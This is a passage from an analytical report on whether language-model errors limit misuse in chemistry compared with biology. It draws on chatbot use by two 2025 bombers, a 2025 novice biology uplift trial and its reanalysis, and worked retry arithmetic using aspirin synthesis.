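Aum, a rich organisation, failed, while one man succeeded in the Norwegian case. This may be because success depends heavily on the field, as Danzig believes, or because a single careful person can avoid the problems of a badly run group. Two cases are too few to tell these explanations apart.

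### Plotters who used chatbots

Two people who carried out attacks in the United States in 2025 had consulted a chatbot about explosives. Las Vegas police reported that the soldier who blew up a Tesla Cybertruck outside a hotel in January had asked ChatGPT about explosives while planning the attack. OpenAI responded that the model had given publicly available information and warned against harmful or illegal activities. US authorities said the man who bombed a fertility clinic in Palm Springs in May had used an AI chat program to look up information about explosives.

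Neither attack used a toxic chemical as a weapon, and the official statements do not establish whether a wrong answer affected the outcome. They also do not establish uplift, because a record of an attacker's questions does not show how he would have managed with a search engine instead of a language model.

The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, published in October 2026, treats such an attack as yet to happen. It considers cyber, biological and chemical attacks and makes nine predictions about how the first might occur. Testable predictions are useful, but they are no substitute for a case in which investigators know what answers someone got from a model and what that person did next.

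In 2024, before these attacks, the National Academies wrote that language models had only modest safeguards against requests for chemical weapons instructions. However, they thought the poor quality of information on the web made it unclear whether the models would increase the risk of effective chemical terrorism. By that reasoning, unreliable answers offer some protection. The argument has become less convincing as models have improved at chemistry, but neither bombing tests it.

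To learn whether a chatbot's errors matter, investigators would need to compare its answers with what the plotter bought, made and abandoned. They could publish the result without technical details, for example by reporting that a suspect followed a wrong instruction, noticed the failure and asked the model for help. Such reports would still miss the cases in which an error would have done the most to prevent an attack, where someone received a bad answer, gave up and never came to police attention.

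## Whether chemical work is more forgiving of errors

A wrong instruction can ruin a week of work or make no difference at all, so a model's error rate does not determine how often its users fail. That also depends on how forgiving the work is, which comes down to four questions:

- How far can an instruction be wrong before the step fails?
- Does the worker notice the failure and find its cause?
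- How much time and material does another attempt take?
- Can the error injure the worker?

Chemistry may be more forgiving than biology of errors that spoil a batch, but less forgiving of errors that injure the person doing the work. A student who spoils a batch of aspirin can start again the same afternoon, but a student who splashes acetic anhydride in their eyes could be badly hurt.

### How errors and retries add up

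The chances of success multiply over the steps of a procedure, as they do over a synthesis route. If each of ten steps works 95% of the time, the whole procedure works about 60% of the time, but at 80% per step it works only about 11% of the time.

Retries can make up much of the difference. If *p* is the chance that the first attempt at a step works, *n* the chance that the worker notices a failure, and *r* the chance that a second attempt works, then:

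chance that the step succeeds = *p* + (1 − *p*) × *n* × *r*

| First attempt works | What happens after a failure | Step succeeds | All ten steps succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | No retry | 95% | 60% |
| 80% | No retry | 80% | 11% |
| 80% | The worker always notices and retries once | 96% | 66% |
| 80% | The worker notices half the time and retries once | 88% | 28% |
| 80% | The worker always notices, but half of the failures come from errors that the model repeats | 89% | 31% |
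| 80% | The worker always notices, but the model repeats every error | 80% | 11% |

A worker who has mediocre instructions but notices every failure (66%) therefore does slightly better than one who has good instructions and never retries (60%). The advantage disappears if the model gives the same wrong answer when the worker asks again. In the fifth row, each step has a 10% chance of having an instruction that can never work, so even unlimited retries would raise the chance of completing the procedure only to 0.9¹⁰ = 35%, unless the worker got better advice elsewhere.

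These figures assume that steps fail independently, which is rarely true when people differ in skill. Suppose half the workers succeed at 95% of steps and the other half at 65%. The average is still 80%, but 31% of the workers would complete all ten steps without a retry, rather than 11%, and nearly all of them would come from the skilled half. An average error rate can therefore make a long procedure look safer from misuse than it is.

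### The 2025 trial in a biology laboratory

The best evidence about novices who act on a model's advice comes from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, a trial of 153 people. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and a goal for each task, but no protocols, and they had to choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. Three of the five tasks formed the core sequence: keeping human cells alive, joining pieces of DNA (molecular cloning) and producing a virus that cannot multiply by itself.

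Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary by the non-profit that ran the trial, gives the success rates for each task:

| Task | Models and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Using a pipette accurately | 82% | 78% |
| Cell culture | 69% | 55% |
| Molecular cloning | 16% | 18% |
| Virus production | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77 people) | 6.6% (5 of 76 people) |

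The difference in the last row is one person and could easily be due to chance. The trial also had less statistical power than its organisers had planned. They had assumed that 19% of the internet group and 40% of the group with models would complete the core tasks. With the rates they saw, the trial had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated that models made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, where a value below 1 would mean that models made success less likely. People who succeeded at cell culture with a model's help tended to do so earlier and in fewer attempts. The trial is therefore good evidence against a very large benefit from the models of mid-2025, but it doesn't rule out a moderate one.

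Active Site explains the low figures in the last row by multiplying the success rates of the three tasks. That calculation assumes the tasks are independent, but the results suggest they are not. Because participants had to succeed at cell culture before they could try virus production, only the rates for cloning and virus production need multiplying. The expected completion rates are then 16% × 18% = 2.9% with models and 18% × 12% = 2.2% without, or about two people in each group. Four people with models and five without completed the sequence. These numbers are very small, but they are consistent with some participants being better at laboratory work than others.

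### Wrong advice in the transcripts

The trial's low success rates might mean that novices lacked practical skill, or that the models gave them wrong instructions. Rodriguez and colleagues, from SecureBio and RAND, looked for evidence of wrong instructions in participants' conversations and laboratory notebooks. They concentrated on how participants chose pieces of DNA from a set and a method for joining them, a part of the cloning task that takes no manual skill.

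The original analysis counted 56 of the 60 people who requested materials as having chosen correctly. Since only 12 people went on to finish the task, practical skill seemed to be the main obstacle. But many of the 56 had requested several pieces, only some of which were right. Rodriguez and colleagues instead counted what each person used in their last attempt:

| Last attempt | People | Share of the 60 |
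|---|---|---|
| Wrong pieces of DNA | 27 | 45% |
| Right pieces, wrong method | 4 | 7% |
| Right pieces and right method | 29 | 48% |

More than half therefore could not have succeeded, however good their practical skills were. Of the 29 who had made the right choices, 12 succeeded, a rate of 41% rather than the 21% implied by the original count.

The 41% may be too high an estimate for everyone else, because the people who chose correctly were probably also more careful at the bench. If all 60 had made the right choices and succeeded at that rate, about 25 would have finished, or 32% of the group. If the others were no more skilled than the 29, the number would be between 12 and 25. *BenchBench-Cloning* (2026), a benchmark that runs models' cloning plans through a simulator, has a similar limitation. The simulator reports the first error that blocks a plan, so the results don't show whether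 the later steps would have worked.

The 45% is the share of people who ended up with the wrong materials, not the models' error rate. Some of these people may have misread or ignored good advice. People without models had to make the same choices, and 18% of them completed the task, compared with 16% of those with models. The models' mistakes are therefore a better explanation for why access to them did not help with cloning than for why cloning was hard. Hong and colleagues had also noticed that the models often produced wrong sequences and reagents, so although people who used them requested their first materials sooner, they were right about as often as the internet group.

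Rodriguez and colleagues also tested newer models on these points. They found that models from 2026 no longer made several of the serious mistakes and answered badly written questions much better than the 2025 models. A new trial could therefore find more uplift. But better answers to the same questions do not show how many more novices would succeed, since 17 of the 29 people who made the right choices still failed.

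Part of the finding probably carries over to chemistry. A chemist also makes decisions before touching any equipment, and choosing the wrong reagent can make the practical work pointless, just as choosing the wrong piece of DNA can. Attributing every failure in a study to poor technique would overlook such errors in either subject.

The error rates from the cloning task do not carry over to chemical synthesis, and the improvement in newer models may not either. A model can work out the right pieces of DNA for the cloning task by reading their sequences carefully. It is harder to deduce whether a chemical reaction will succeed, and more reasoning did not help models predict this in the SynthBench tests. Models could therefore stop making mistakes in cloning plans well before they stop making them in reaction conditions.

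Finding such mistakes takes a lot of work. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, asks how researchers are supposed to notice where a model gave wrong advice in hundreds of pages of conversation. The trial took a team of four more than a year and cost $1.9 million. METR thinks cost is less of a barrier than people might assume, because LAB-Bench, a set of biology questions for models, cost an estimated $2.9 million.

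### The tacit knowledge argument

*Tacit Knowledge*, a Second Thoughts article on AI and biological risk, argues that there is a large gap between having instructions and carrying them out, and that people close it by failing repeatedly under the guidance of somebody experienced. If this is right, a model's errors matter less than they seem to, because a novice without a teacher would usually fail even with perfect instructions.

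Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, object that the term “tacit knowledge” covers skills of very different difficulty. Some are movements that a person has to practise, and others are expert judgements that somebody could write down but usually doesn't. They estimate how long a beginner in biology needs to learn each kind. The last column of the table adds a rough counterpart from making aspirin.

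| Skill | Time to learn in biology | Counterpart with aspirin |
|---|---|---|
| Manual techniques | Days with supervision, weeks without | Weighing and filtering |
| Running a procedure in order and on time | Weeks to months | Heating, cooling and filtering at the right moments |
| Recognising common failures | Weeks to months | Seeing that the crystals are still wet |
| Adapting a procedure | Months to years | Using unfamiliar glassware |
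| Diagnosing failures that no manual covers | Years | Explaining a melting point that none of the usual causes fits |

SecureBio's scientists estimated the times from experience, and nobody has made similar estimates for the aspirin column. The trial offers a partial check. Cell culture requires sterile technique and the ability to judge by eye whether cells are healthy, which many consider typical tacit knowledge. Yet 55% of the people who had only the internet learned it within eight weeks without a teacher, far more than Hong and colleagues had expected.

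Both groups in the trial rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single model. Videos may convey skills that text cannot, and anyone with an internet connection can watch them. This weakens the claim that a lack of tacit knowledge stops novices, but it also leaves less for a model to add. The trial offers little support for Brent and McKelvey's view that models can convey tacit knowledge in words, because participants who used the models more were not clearly more likely to succeed at cell culture.

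Second Thoughts compares biology to plumbing or surgery and contrasts it with other sciences, which suggests that chemistry is easier to learn from written instructions. Danzig's remark that trained chemists can follow the recipe also suggests this. But both are judgements by people who study biological weapons, and chemists also learn filtration, distillation and crystallisation by watching and practising. Without a trial in which novices carry out a synthesis, nobody can say how the two subjects compare.

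### How far an instruction can be wrong

Chemistry may tolerate larger errors than biology because its materials are often more stable. Salicylic acid can sit on a bench overnight without harm, whereas human cells need regular feeding and one careless movement can contaminate them. Some chemical procedures are also short. Making aspirin from salicylic acid takes one reaction, while participants in the biology trial faced weeks of linked work.

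Partial success is also often useful in chemistry, so a mistake that only lowers the yield is much less serious than one that stops the reaction. After ten steps with an 80% yield each, the chemist still has 11% of the maximum possible product. If each step instead had an 80% chance of working and otherwise gave nothing, the chemist would end up with no product 89% of the time.

Errors in quantities can matter a little or a lot. Suppose an aspirin procedure calls for three times as much acetic anhydride as the reaction needs. If a model halves that amount, there is still 1.5 times as much as needed, so the mistake may make little difference. If the model instead calls for only half of what the reaction needs, at most half of the salicylic acid can react. A student who starts with 2.00 g of salicylic acid would then get at most 1.30 g of aspirin, mixed with at least 1.00 g of unreacted salicylic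 acid.

Chemical work is less forgiving of a wrong substance, such as methanol in place of acetic anhydride, because care can't make up for it. Some reactions also fail after a small change that seems harmless, such as the change of catalyst in the SynthBench pairs or a trace of water. In the aspirin reaction, water uses up a little of the acetic anhydride, which usually doesn't matter because there is plenty, but other reactions stop altogether if the flask is damp.

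The advantage of short procedures also depends on the target. Complex compounds can take seven or more steps, and the failure rates of onepot.ai's agent suggest that even standard reactions fail often enough to make syntheses that long a problem.

Jia and colleagues argue that many biological protocols tolerate a fair amount of user error. Cells, unlike chemicals, can also recover, because a healthy remnant of a badly treated culture may grow back. However, the cloning task in the trial required two products whose sequences matched the reference exactly, apart from a few permitted variations. This requirement is closer to getting a molecule's structure right than to getting a good yield.

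It is unknown whether chemistry tolerates language models' errors better than biology does. There is evidence on how sensitive particular reactions are, but not on how often procedures containing a model's mistakes still give the product. To find out, researchers would have to carry out such procedures and count the successes. Benchmarks that compare procedures with a patent or a published record do not test this. Tolerance probably varies more from one reaction to the next than between the two subjects.

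### Whether the worker notices

The student who used too little acetic anhydride has 2.31 g of white powder. The maximum possible amount of aspirin is 2.61 g, so the yield appears to be a good 88%, but 43% of the powder is unreacted salicylic acid, which is also a white solid. Measuring the melting point would reveal the problem, since a mixture usually melts at a lower temperature and over a wider range than the pure compound, but the student has to know that the test is necessary.

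Some failures in chemistry are easier to see than others, such as when no crystals form, the mixture turns dark or the product weighs almost nothing. The same is true of biology, where a contaminated dish can turn cloudy and dead cells float. In both subjects, failures are harder to detect when something forms and looks right.

A worker who notices a failure must also find its cause, or the second attempt will repeat the first. In the biology trial, participants could try as often as they liked and get DNA sequencing results within a day, a better check than most beginners in chemistry would have. Even so, 27 of the 60 people who requested materials were still using the wrong pieces of DNA in their last attempt. Not all of them will have got far enough to send a sample, and some may have given up early. But the result resembles the fifth and sixth rows of the first table, where retries achieve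 little because the underlying error remains.

Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may lack the knowledge to recognise a wrong or incomplete answer, or to know what to ask next. Between the second and eighth weeks, participants with models became less convinced that the models were helping, while those without them became more convinced that models would have helped. Users can apparently sense that advice is unreliable without being able to tell which part of it is wrong.

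A better model could help with the diagnosis, and leading models do well on AISI's written troubleshooting questions. But GPT-5.4's main weakness in *ChemExplain* was picking the wrong cause. The user also has to report the right observations, and 40% of the participants with access to models in the biology trial never uploaded a picture.

There is direct evidence in biology that novices often fail to correct a mistake even with unlimited attempts, but the evidence in chemistry is only indirect and comes from questions put to models and from experts' grades. A teaching laboratory could test this in chemistry fairly cheaply. Students would make a harmless compound from procedures that contained known mistakes, such as a wrong quantity or a missing purification step, and the researchers would record who noticed, how soon, and whether a model helped them find the cause. The researchers would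 have to leave out any mistake that could hurt someone.

### What another attempt costs

A second batch of aspirin takes an hour or two and a few grams of cheap ingredients. Cell culture is slower, because cells take days to grow and the task in the trial required three rounds in a row. A beginner could attempt aspirin ten times in the time it takes to attempt cell culture once, so simple chemistry is more forgiving by this measure.

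The advantage shrinks in a long synthesis, because each step uses up the product of the one before. Suppose again that ten steps each work 80% of the time. If a failure costs only that one step, a chemist will need 10 ÷ 0.8 = 12.5 attempts at individual steps on average to reach the end. If every failure destroys all the material made so far and forces the chemist to begin again, the average is:

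(1 ÷ 0.8¹⁰ − 1) ÷ (1 − 0.8) = about 42

The work more than triples, even though the instructions are no worse. Real projects fall between these extremes, since chemists seldom use all their material on a step they do not trust. Biologists can often avoid starting over by freezing some of their cells and growing more later, while a chemist who runs out of an intermediate compound has to make it again.

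Materials can also limit the number of attempts, since someone who cannot easily replace an ingredient can make only a few mistakes before running out. The same error rate in a model's advice would then stop more people than it would in a well-stocked teaching laboratory.

The biology trial spared participants most of these difficulties. Its organisers supplied the equipment and materials, so, as Hong and colleagues point out, participants did not have to acquire them or set up a laboratory. The organisers also separated the tasks by providing working DNA for virus production, so a failure in cloning did not spoil the next task. Even so, only nine of the 153 participants completed the core sequence.

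The time and materials used in a single attempt are well known in both chemistry and biology, because laboratories record them. Evidence on how many attempts a novice with a model needs exists only for biology, where models clearly reduced the number for one task, cell culture. Benchmarks seldom provide such evidence, since most test only a single answer. *BenchBench-Cloning* lists this as a limitation of its own test and notes that scientists can ask a model to revise a plan after seeing a result. Chemistry agents have revised procedures after error messages from a robot, but an error message uses up no material.

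### Whether an error injures the worker

Hazard is the strongest reason to think that chemistry is less forgiving, because an injury can end the attempt altogether. In the ten-step example with one retry, the chance of finishing falls from 66% to 56% if one failure in ten hurts the worker badly enough to stop the work. The drop is moderate because most failures in the example are harmless, and it would be larger in more dangerous work.

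Biological work can also injure people, but often more slowly. Someone who catches an infection from a culture may not know it for days and may keep working, whereas a chemical burn is obvious at once. The danger also depends on the materials a person handles, not only on the field. Growing ordinary human cells, for example, is safer than many routine chemical reactions.

The biology trial was not designed to measure this danger. Active Site explains that the participants had safety training, used low-risk materials and worked under the continuous supervision of safety officers. Safety also counts for little in written tests. In the QFANG study, for example, it was worth only 10 of 100 points.

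The hazards of individual chemicals are thoroughly documented, so it is reasonable to expect wrong advice to cause more injuries in chemistry than in cell culture, though how many more is unknown. A chemical version of the biology trial could help measure the difference, and Active Site names chemical synthesis as a practical skill that researchers could study by extending its method.
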